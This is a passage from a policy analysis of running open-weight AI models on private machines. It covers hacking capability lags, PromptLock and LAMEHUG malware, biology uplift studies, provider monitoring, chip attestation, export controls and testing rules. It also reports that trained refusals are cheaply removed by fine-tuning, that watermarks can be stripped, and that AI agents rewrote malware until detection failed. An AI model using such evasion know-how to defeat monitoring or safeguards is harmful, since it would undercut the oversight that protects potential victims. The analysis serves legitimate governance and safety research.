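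A small model is likely to do worse in a long attack. A 100-million-token run on "The Last Ones" would take an RTX 3090 about 17 hours, assuming that one token in 20 is output, so speed alone wouldn't rule out such an attack. But the card has so little memory left for the conversation that the model would have to keep summarising its work, and the summaries might leave out a password it had found or a machine it had already searched.

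AISI's measure of task length gives a sense of how far behind a local model could be. A model's "80% time horizon" is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes four times out of five. If this doubles at a steady rate, then:

frontier horizon ÷ local horizon = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If locally run models lag the frontier by twelve months, the frontier model could handle tasks about six times as long as they can. With AISI's earlier estimate of eight months, the tasks would be less than three times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then improved faster than either estimate predicted, so the ratio may now be larger than six.

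### Malware that calls a local model

Researchers at New York University built PromptLock, a ransomware prototype that uses a locally run AI model, for an academic study. Ransomware locks a victim's files and demands payment for their return. PromptLock sent instructions through the local-model program Ollama to gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card, and the model wrote the code for searching, copying and encrypting the files. Because the model ran locally, no AI company could have noticed the requests or closed an account. In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock and called it the first ransomware powered by AI. The researchers soon explained that it was theirs, and ESET had found no victims.

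Slightly earlier, in July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described a real attack using LAMEHUG, malware that it linked to the Russian military hacking group APT28. LAMEHUG used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to write commands for collecting information from infected computers. That model also runs on a gaming card, but the hackers used a copy hosted through Hugging Face, so a company could in principle see and block the requests.

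PromptLock's design does not seem to have caught on quickly. Check Point Research found early in 2026 that most criminals who tried local models were disappointed with them. A model file of more than 10 GB is also conspicuous on a victim's computer, and many office machines would run the model slowly. Attackers can avoid both problems by keeping the model on their own machine, but then the malware has to contact it over the internet, which gives defenders some traffic to look for. Ordinary malware needs no model, so criminals have little reason to accept these disadvantages unless the model makes the attack much more adaptable.

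### When GLM-5.3's ability might reach a gaming card

Past lags give two ways to estimate when a small model will roughly match GLM-5.3. The first uses the delay between large open-weight models and small ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025, and a 32-billion-parameter model passed that score six months later. Qwen3.8-27B came within a point of GLM-5.2 on a general index after two months. Adding two to six months to GLM-5.3's August release gives a date between October 2026 and February 2027.

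The other estimate starts from Mythos Preview, which GLM-5.3 nearly matches at building exploits. Local models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months on public tests, and perhaps 10 to 16 on private ones. Hacking an unfamiliar system is more like a private test, because the developer can't train the model on the answers. A lag of 10 to 16 months from April 2026 would put local models at Mythos Preview's level between February and August 2027.

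The later range is more plausible, since the earlier one relies on science questions and general scores. CAISI's results show how misleading these can be. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, close to Mythos Preview's 92.9%. But on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored only 41.7%, compared with 80.1% for Mythos Preview.

Even that range could be off by many months in either direction. GLM-5.3 became much better at hacking without a new base model, so a developer might get a similar gain from a small model through further training. But a small base model may lack the knowledge that such training draws on, and may never become reliable enough for an attack with dozens of steps. A model running on a gaming card could therefore match GLM-5.3 at building exploits in 2027 and still be much worse at taking over a network. By then, server-sized models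 will almost certainly have improved again.

### Whether defenders can use the delay

AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to use closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which gave early access to trusted defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months after Mythos Preview, so the defenders had roughly a four-month head start against attackers with a server. Against attackers limited to a gaming card, the head start would be 10 to 16 months if the estimate above is right.

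But finding a vulnerability doesn't protect users until they receive the fix, and attackers can use a published fix to find the vulnerability. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this for Epoch AI. Mozilla publishes the code of its Firefox browser, so fixes are often visible before users receive them. The team gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each Firefox version came out. The model built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, each for about $1,000 of computation. A victim only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

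This result supports the pessimistic view, because early access for defenders produces more fixes, and each published fix gives attackers a clue. But the experiment also shows that good defences still work. GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome, even though the team spent about $100,000 on computation. (Anthropic's cheap Chrome exploit may have had an easier target, such as a version with a known flaw.) The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also depended on a second, unpublished vulnerability. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after the team reported it, which should make later attacks harder.

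An attacker at home with a single graphics card would struggle to finish a browser attack before updates made most of it out of date. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. GLM-5.2 cost AISI an estimated $46 per 100 million tokens, so if GLM-5.3 costs about the same, $1,000 buys roughly 2.2 billion tokens. An RTX 3090 would need about 15 days to process that many, even if it could run an equally capable model. Ten cards working on separate ideas could be fast enough, and so could a rented server.

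By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert of Interconnects thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence that the release caused no immediate disaster. But investigators can rarely tell which model helped an attacker, and a month is a short time to plan, carry out and discover a major intrusion.

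The delay is therefore most useful where software makers can update nearly everyone automatically. It helps much less with old routers, factory equipment and hospital devices that go years without an update. Attackers who want to exploit these don't have to finish before the next weekly update, so a slow gaming card would be fast enough once a small model is good enough. They can already rent a server to run GLM-5.3. A home machine would mainly let them work without a cloud company having a record of it.

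### What models add to biological weapons

Cyberattacks can happen entirely on computers. But to make a biological weapon, someone has to obtain a dangerous organism or the material to make one, keep it alive, produce enough of it and find a way to spread it. These steps take equipment and practical skills, such as noticing when a culture has gone wrong. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its biological attacks failed.

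Models do very well on written tests. In April 2025 the non-profit SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8% right, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The next month, Anthropic reported that people using Claude Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons that scored about 2.5 times as high as those by people with only the internet.

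Much less of that advantage carried over to real laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Participants attempted harmless tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus, half with access to leading language models and half with only the internet. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. The model users did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. The researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. Few people in either group completed the core series, so the trial could have missed a real benefit, and models have improved a great deal since.

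These studies used hosted models. The most direct test of an open-weight model is OpenAI's own, from August 2025. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, which runs on a desktop AI computer, OpenAI trained a copy to be as good at biology as possible. The copy still did worse than o3, and was at best slightly better than open-weight models already available. For GLM-5.2, CAISI tested only how readily the model answered sensitive biology questions. It answered more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI did not score whether the answers were correct, so a detailed reply could still have badly misled someone.

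Small models are probably less useful in biology than in hacking. They have trouble storing specialist facts. Users can partly make up for this by supplying scientific papers, but they have to know which papers matter. Wrong answers are also harder to detect in biology. A hacking agent can run its exploit and see within seconds whether it works, while someone following bad laboratory advice may lose weeks before noticing.

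Slow hardware offers no protection against biological weapons, because a person planning one project may need only a few hundred answers. If small models become good enough, a delay of 10 to 16 months will help defenders much less than it does in software. Companies that make DNA to order could improve their customer checks in that time, but new vaccines and better disease surveillance usually take years.

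## What monitoring and safeguards lose on a private machine

A company that hosts a model can see what its users ask and can stop serving them. It can do neither when someone runs the model at home. How much this matters depends on how well the company's monitoring works, and on whether the protections built into the weights still work without it.

### How a provider monitors its users

Monitoring starts with the account. Providers hold at least an email address, and paying customers also supply a card. Ansari notes that Anthropic collects identity documents or biometric data in some circumstances, but that an account login is a weaker check than those banks perform on customers. People can also use someone else's account. In one case described by Anthropic, hackers stole a company's API key, the code its software used to reach an AI service, and used it for about three weeks to attack other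 organisations. Their requests would have appeared to come from the company whose key they stole.

Providers of hosted models log what each account does. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, according to Ansari, and Google keeps them for 60 or 90 days depending on the model. OpenAI lets some business customers keep their content out of these logs, so even hosted use isn't always logged.

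Automatic systems search this material for signs of misuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers (models that sort text or images into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. This simple method accounted for 12,614 of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse, in the first half of 2026. A classifier that looks for previously unknown images accounted for another 2,018.

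Some misuse is visible only across many messages. OpenAI points out that a message may seem harmless on its own but cause concern when read as part of a longer conversation or alongside other conversations. A provider can also compare accounts. If twenty accounts each write a few political comments, each account looks ordinary until the provider sees that they all work from the same instructions.

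Trained staff review conversations that the automatic systems flag. They look at the surrounding messages and the user's earlier behaviour, then dismiss the case, act on it or pass it on for a fuller investigation. If they find a serious violation, OpenAI closes the account, bans the person's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. That figure includes accounts banned for breaking its commercial terms or connecting from unsupported countries, so it is a poor measure of how many were dangerous.

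Providers also contact the authorities in a small number of cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It doesn't require the user to have named a target, a method and a time, because people planning violence may not mention all three.

| Step | What it needs | What remains with a downloaded model on a private machine |
|---|---|---|
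| Account and payment identity | An account the user must have | At most, a record of the download |
| Logging | Text that passes through the provider's servers | Whatever the user's own software saves on disk |
| Automatic classifiers | A filter the user can't switch off | A filter only if the user chooses to run one |
| Analysis across conversations | Records from many sessions and accounts | Nothing |
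| Human review | Flagged text and staff to read it | Nothing |
| Suspension | Control over access to the model | Nothing, since the user has the file |
| Reports to authorities | Someone who sees the misuse and can identify the user | Reports from victims, banks or social networks, usually after the harm |

The seven steps depend on each other. Classifiers and reviewers need text to examine, and a ban needs an account to close. When someone runs the model locally, no provider receives the text or holds an account, so all seven steps fail at once. Investigators who seize the computer may still find saved conversations, but they first need some other reason to suspect its owner.

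### Four settings with different degrees of control

People often use "local" and "open-weight" as if both meant "unsupervised". In practice, a company or an employer often keeps some control.

| Setting | Who outside can see the text | Who outside can limit the use |
|---|---|---|
| A model the user downloaded, on the user's own machine | Nobody | Nobody |
| A model the phone maker ships | Normally nobody | The phone maker, through filters, updates and its app store |
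| An open-weight model on a third party's servers | The host, if it inspects or keeps the text | The host, through filters, usage limits and bans |
| A downloaded model on an employer's managed laptop | The employer, if it installs suitable software | The employer, by blocking programs or deleting files |

Apple and Google both ship small language models with their phones. Apps use Apple's model through the operating system, which checks requests and answers with Apple's filter. Gemini Nano on Android works similarly, and according to Google's developer documentation, the system keeps no record of a request after answering it. Logging, human review and reports to the police are therefore missing here too. But the company chooses the model, can replace it in an update and can remove an app that breaks its rules from its store. Most of these controls don't apply when a phone owner installs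 an app that runs a downloaded model, although the store can still refuse to carry the app.

A company that hosts an open-weight model can use nearly all the monitoring and safeguards that OpenAI can, if it wants to. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes three options. The host could verify its customers' identities, though critics see a conflict with privacy rules. It could scan requests automatically and keep logs only when a very precise detector finds a particular kind of misuse. It could also look for unusual patterns of computation, such as those from searching large amounts of code for vulnerabilities. The last option works only if misuse needs far more computation than other work, but ordinary coding agents now use a great deal too.

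A host's controls can also keep working after someone modifies the model. Ansari distinguishes behaviour trained into the weights, which such changes can remove, from controls that run outside the model. If someone uploads a version that never refuses, the host can still apply its own filter, limit usage and close the account. A customer who rents a bare machine gets much less supervision, because the cloud company doesn't normally see the text. Some networks split one model across many volunteers' computers, so there is no single host to monitor its use.

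On a managed laptop, the employer's software can list installed programs, block llama.cpp or record what appears on the screen. Most employers do this to protect company data and keep out malicious software. They can't compare thousands of users as OpenAI can, but a supervisor knows who the employee is and can take the laptop away.

Monitoring fails completely only in the first setting, but anyone with a suitable computer of their own can choose that setting. A careful host or employer therefore restrains only the people who keep using its systems.

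### Ansari's inventory of controls

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy is the most systematic attempt to list what governments could require while models are running. It has twenty mechanisms. Six monitor use, for example by counting tokens per request. Seven verify claims, such as which model produced an answer, and seven enforce limits, for example by filtering output or suspending a customer.

Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms already have commercial components in use. Two more could be ready in two or three years, two need substantial research, and one, measuring the energy use of each request, is speculative. These ratings are based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. They show that providers sell the components, but a government would still have to find out whether they work well enough. The ratings also involve judgement. A second person independently rated seven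 of the mechanisms and gave the same rating to five.

Ansari then assesses how well each mechanism works against different opponents. Ansari judges 13 of the 20 adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user, and three against a user with the resources of a state. Against a state that runs models on its own infrastructure, none is adequate and 17 fail outright.

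The taxonomy does not rate local use. Ansari treats it as a gap in coverage because a model running on someone's own computer has "no shared monitoring substrate at all". The closest rated case is a state that hosts its own models, where most mechanisms fail because the state works outside any provider's platform. A hobbyist with a gaming card also works outside these platforms, without needing a state's resources. Usage limits may be even less effective against the hobbyist. Ansari gives them partial credit against states because a state still has to go through a provider's platform to reach commercial scale, but someone writing phishing emails at home never has to.

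Ansari falls back on governing the hardware in such cases. That is hard with graphics cards people already own, so much of the remaining hope depends on the model file.

### Refusals and other safeguards in the weights

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its trained refusals cheaply.

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, with poor results so far. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of a Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering. They scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. After the most effective kind of tampering, every model, including the hardened versions, scored above 0.74 and lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test.

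Developers of defences against hostile retraining often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but independent testers needed only several hundred to defeat them, according to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues. Even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The paper identifies only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it against hostile retraining before release.

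### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A refusal hides knowledge that the model still has. A more promising approach is to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their method had two stages:

1. A keyword filter flagged any document with at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on the subject. This caught about 8% of the documents.
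2. In the milder version, a classifier reviewed the documents flagged for the last phase of training and put back those that looked harmless. The strict version left all of them out.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They did no better than chance on questions about biological threats when they couldn't compare the answer options. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of the removed material, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand.

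That is less than 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens used to train the models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already had the right text. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computation is cheap, but expect getting the text to be the main obstacle. The test questions and documents they used, which are fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000 to make. The difficulty of getting the text may stop a lone amateur, but anyone who manages it can share the retrained model.

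Another weakness of the filtered models was that they could answer questions about a relevant paper when O'Brien and colleagues gave them its abstract. An additional safeguard blocked this, but it failed once the attacker had also retrained the model. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right paper may not need a model to read it. That argument is fair when the person needs a single fact, but less convincing for a long project in which the model has to connect many papers.

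Several groups have since tried to improve on filtering. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents weakened the model much less, to the level of an unfiltered model trained with one thirtieth of the computation. The model filtered by words and phrases could still learn to refuse medical questions, despite concerns that a model might need to know a subject to recognise it.

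Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, added one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much retraining the model needed to match an unfiltered one. Compared with filtering alone, this method required three times as much retraining for the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, and 20 times as much for the largest, with about a billion.

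| Method | Largest model | Retraining needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering biological-threat text (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion parameters | Up to 305 million tokens, under $100 |
| Filtering medical documents (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering plus suppression (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens |
| Filtering viral proteins (Maiwald and colleagues) | 3 billion, a protein model | 12–20 hours on one H100, $47–79 |

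The studies define recovery differently, so the rows are not directly comparable, but the absolute amounts are all small. By the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, 2.09 million tokens of retraining would take an H100 less than a minute. The suppressed model stayed behind the filtered one on medical questions for longer than that, so its score on medical text alone probably understates the protection.

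Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that read protein sequences instead of language. Filtering hurt larger models more, and larger models were also harder to restore. If both trends continued to 30 billion parameters, filtering might protect a language model that fits on a laptop better than these experiments suggest. None of these studies tested a model that large.

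*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a different approach, designed to allow for filtering mistakes. It steers unwanted knowledge into one part of the model during training, so that the developer can erase that part afterwards. The method removed biology knowledge while reducing other abilities less than filtering did. The developer could also keep an unerased copy for trusted users.

These safeguards help against only some kinds of misuse. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering training data to work for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Fraud and propaganda need fluent text, and a developer can't filter out persuasive writing without ruining the model. Hacking is a difficult case in between, because much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming. Filtering works best for biology, where small models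 already lack many specialist facts. It does nothing about the unfiltered models people have already downloaded.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. It can't prevent misuse, but it could help a social network or an investigator recognise machine-written text. In a well-known method from 2023, a secret key divides the vocabulary in two before each token, and the program slightly favours one half. A detector with the key counts the favoured tokens:

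z = (favoured tokens − half of all tokens) ÷ √(all tokens ÷ 4)

If 140 of 200 tokens come from the favoured halves, z is 40 ÷ 7.1, or about 5.7. Ordinary text would score that high less than once in 100 million times.

Watermarks work well on hosted services. Google tested its version, SynthID-Text, on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no drop in users' ratings. But the program that picks each token adds this kind of watermark, and on a private machine the user can choose one that doesn't. Stanford researchers have trained models to produce a watermark from the weights alone, but it faded when they trained the models further on normal text, so ordinary fine-tuning could erase it by accident. Rewriting the text with a second model can also weaken a watermark.

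Watermarks in open-weight models might identify careless users, but someone running a covert campaign has good reason to remove them. Most platforms would also have to check for several developers' watermarks to catch much.

### How much hosted monitoring catches

Published cases show that many serious misusers still use hosted models, where monitoring can find them. Anthropic describes a suspected Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operators used Claude at every stage, from researching targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected their malware, AI agents rewrote it until the product no longer did. The group could presumably have afforded a server to run a large open-weight model, but it used a hosted one, and Anthropic found the group, cut off its access and shared what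 the company had learned.

Capability is probably the main attraction of hosted models for people who misuse them. According to ReliaQuest, a security company, criminals weigh capability, reliability, cost and control when they choose among frontier, uncensored open-weight and small models. As the gap in ability between hosted and local models widens, people with difficult tasks have more reason to accept the risk of discovery. A scammer whose local model already writes good messages still has little reason to switch, because the task is easy.

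Hosted monitoring also has serious failures. The espionage group stole a great deal before Anthropic stopped it, and the company whose API key was stolen lost control of it for weeks. Providers sometimes leave safeguards off, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody knows how many misusers providers never notice. Assuming that hosted monitoring is perfect would therefore exaggerate what local inference takes away.

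Running a model on a private machine weakens safeguards only against misuse that a provider would have caught and that the local model can do well enough. Today that probably includes a good deal of fraud, harassment and propaganda, and some simple hacking. It includes much less of the most sophisticated misuse, though that share will grow as local models improve.

### Whether banned users move to local models

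No published study has tracked where banned users go, but Check Point Research found forum members of every skill level looking into self-hosted models, partly to avoid bans. Flashpoint reports that criminals gained easy access to open-source AI in the first half of 2026. It counted over 22 million posts about using AI for crime, but that total covers every kind of AI and measures talk and advertising rather than use.

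Other ways round a ban seem more common so far than running a local model. At the cheap end of the criminal market, free tools and stolen access to legitimate services are often still the default, according to Rapid7 (2026), another security company. Only some of the most expensive criminal services claim to run their own models, and such claims are sometimes false. Many banned users open new accounts, like the man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, operators may also use different models at different points in their work. A ban might therefore move only one task to a local model.

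Providers could reduce the uncertainty about how many banned users move to local models by publishing how many return under new accounts. Those who never return may have given up, changed provider or moved to a local model, and the provider can't tell which. Seized computers would be better evidence, particularly if investigators could compare the date of a ban with the date of the first model download.

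### The privacy that comes with it

Running a model locally defeats monitoring, but it also protects the great majority of users, who have done nothing wrong. A hosted provider may keep a conversation for weeks, show it to a reviewer or hand it to a court. People ask models about illnesses, debts, marriages and legal trouble, and some live under governments that would punish them for their questions. With a local model, they don't have to trust a company's staff, its security or its government.

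Monitoring also leads to mistaken bans. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in six months, received about 398,000 appeals, and reversed 42,000 of the bans, or roughly one for every nine appeals. The number of mistakes could be higher, since most people didn't appeal. A person running a model locally can't lose access because a classifier misread harmless text, such as a murder scene in a novel.

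Ansari argues that monitoring individual queries is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. The argument is stronger for private machines, because to see the queries a provider would see, a government would have to put software on people's own computers that reads what they type to a model. This software would expose every ordinary user's queries, while anyone determined to avoid it could run an open-source program without it.

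## Which points of control remain

Nobody outside the home can see what someone asks a model on a private computer, but governments can act earlier, when companies make the chip, train the model or distribute the file. They can also act later, because a person who wants to do harm must then send messages, collect money, order materials or break into a system. Many of these measures, though, barely affect a person with one machine.

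### Gaming cards under export rules

US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance:

total processing performance = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

In October 2023 the US government restricted sales to China of chips with a performance rating of 4,800 or more, including gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, can perform about 330 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a rating of about 5,300. Nvidia responded in December 2023 with a slightly slower card for China, the RTX 4090 D, and released a slower version of the RTX 5090 for China in 2025.

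The table shows ratings calculated from Nvidia's published speeds. The last column is the upper limit for one user running a 27-billion-parameter model at 4.9 bits per weight, which takes up 16.5 GB.

| Card | Rating | Memory | Bandwidth | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 2,300 | 24 GB | 936 GB/s | 57 tokens/s |
| RTX 4090 | 5,300 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | 61 tokens/s |
| RTX 4090 D (China) | 4,700 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | 61 tokens/s |
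| RTX 5090 | 6,700 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 109 tokens/s |
| RTX 5090 D (China) | 4,750 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 109 tokens/s |
| RTX 5090 D V2 (China) | 4,750 | 24 GB | 1,344 GB/s | 81 tokens/s |

The RTX 5090 D has 29% less arithmetic performance than the RTX 5090 but the same memory and bandwidth, so it should generate text for one person just as fast. In April 2025 the US government began restricting some chips by memory bandwidth as well. In August Nvidia replaced the 5090 D with the 5090 D V2, which has less memory and less bandwidth. The V2 should still run the model faster than an RTX 3090, whose bandwidth is well below the limit.

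These controls make more sense as a way to stop companies from building data centres out of gaming cards than as a way to limit home users. Workshops in China have rebuilt RTX 4090s with 48 GB of memory for use in servers. Someone at home can easily use a laptop instead of a gaming card, and Puri found that export rules restricted none of the MacBook chips in a comparison covering several generations.

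Controls on new sales also don't affect machines people already own. The market-research firm Jon Peddie Research counted about 35 million desktop graphics cards shipped in 2024. If only one in ten could hold a useful model, that year added about 3.5 million capable machines, not counting Macs. A government that wanted to stop local inference this way would have to ration a popular consumer product for years before it saw much effect.

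### Controls built into chips

Some researchers want chips to enforce rules themselves. Most proposals rely on attestation, in which a chip proves what it is running:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip that its owner can't read.
2. The chip records facts about its work, such as which control software it has loaded and how many other chips it is connected to.
3. It signs this record with the key.
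4. A regulator or the manufacturer checks the signature and sends back a permit. Without one, the chip slows down or stops.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests limiting how much computation a chip can do without attestation. It favours this approach because anyone could still download a model, while the checks would happen wherever it ran. One design it discusses, FlexHEG, adds a protected processor that checks whether the AI chip is following agreed rules. Researchers at RAND have proposed a simpler control that lets a chip communicate only with a fixed set of others. That would suit gaming cards, because a card could still run games on its own but couldn't join a large cluster. This control also wouldn't restrict local inference.

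Attestation is easier in a data centre, which has a permanent connection, professional staff and an address that inspectors can visit. A home user may keep the computer offline, refuse updates or physically tamper with the card. The chip's arithmetic also doesn't show whether a request is harmful, since a phishing email and a birthday message require the same kind of calculation. Control software would have to read the text to distinguish them, which brings back the privacy problems of monitoring people's own computers.

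Nvidia has already tried to restrict one use of a gaming card. In February 2021 it launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and halved its speed, so that more cards would go to gamers. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally published a driver that removed the limit. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that bypassed the limiter completely. Mining is a narrow, repetitive calculation, so it should be much easier to detect than misuse of a language model.

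Nvidia now opposes remote shutdown features in its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. Foreign customers may also distrust such features. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, a data-centre chip made for the Chinese market. *The Open-Weight Paradox* acknowledges that older hardware, large-scale attestation and civil liberties remain difficult problems.

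### Identity checks on rented machines

People who want to run a model too large for their own hardware usually have to rent computing power, which gives governments another company to regulate. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, applies to chips used for running models as well as training them. Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. Data centres that already supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

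An individual needs far less computing power than this. The German technology site KIberblick lists a four-bit version of GLM-5.3 at 467 GB, which would fit on four H200s. Renting them at $3 an hour each would cost about $2,000 a week. The Chinese-company rule starts at the equivalent of about 750 H100s, so only a general identity check would cover such a small order. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, but its proposed reporting requirement concerned the training of large models.

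An identity check shows who rented the machines, but not what they asked the model. An attacker, a student or a small software company could each rent four chips and keep them busy, so the check would rarely stop an attack in advance. It would be more useful if investigators traced an attack to a rented server and needed to know who had rented it. Criminals could still use stolen identities or find a host in a country with weaker rules.

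For ordinary customers, the checks mean paperwork and some loss of privacy, which is easier to justify for someone renting hundreds of chips than for someone renting one. The checks will also cover less over time. If a model as good as GLM-5.3 at building exploits fits on a gaming card in 2027, people who want that ability will no longer need to rent chips.

### Why small models fall below training thresholds

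Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. A model with 3.8 billion active parameters, such as Qwen4-35B-A3B, would therefore need about 440 trillion training tokens to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. Meta used 15 trillion for Llama 3. Even a dense 27-billion-parameter model would need about 62 trillion. A model that fits on a gaming card will almost always fall below the threshold, however capable it is.

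The EU law still covers some small models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the European Commission treats 10^23 training operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Training a model with 3.8 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.4 × 10^23 operations, which is above that threshold. Developers of general-purpose models have duties that mostly concern documentation and copyright, and open-source releases are exempt from some of them. Only developers of models that pose systemic risk must also test for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents.

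The rules for modified models have a similar gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who changes a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. Reaching that threshold for the model above would take one H100 about 12 years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents, weakened the safeguards of a hosted OpenAI model. That change would fall below the threshold.

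Lowering the threshold would catch more small models, but many of them would be harmless. Puri found a similar problem when comparing misuse with ordinary business computing. Testing what a model can do is a better way to decide which ones need attention.

### Testing models before release

In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed requiring that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, be tested for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. A useful test of an open-weight model would have to include a version with its refusals removed, since users can easily make one.

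A capability test could cover a small model that falls far below any training-compute threshold. But someone has to decide which models to test, and by 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, many of them modified versions of others. Regulators could oversee a few dozen major developers, but they could not check every modified model that hobbyists upload.

Modifying a model can make it much more capable. On ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's V8 component, Z.ai reported 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and 54.4 for GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model. On another exploit test with a two-hour limit, the score rose from 29 to 105. A regulator who had approved GLM-5.2 would have learned little about what further training could add. Z.ai, a large developer, would presumably have submitted the new model too, but groups with fewer resources might achieve smaller gains without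 telling anyone.

Testing also delays releases. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), he argued that models would wait in long queues for approval and that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones, which would not face the same limits. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might agree to testing for biological weapons risks, because it has its own reasons to fear such weapons.

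### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai tried a voluntary staged release with GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026 it announced the model but withheld the weights, because the model had become better at hacking than expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company gave selected security partners access in controlled environments while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. It said its models had already found more than 2,400, including over 1,000 of critical or high severity.

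The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. Unsloth released compressed copies the same day, the smallest of which is 217 GB. GLM-5.3 Flash, the lighter version, had come out a day earlier. According to KIberblick, it has 320 billion parameters, so it would need about 196 GB at 4.9 bits per weight, too much for a gaming card. At an average of 2.3 bits, it would need about 92 GB and fit on a desktop AI box with 128 GB of memory, but the model would probably be much less reliable.

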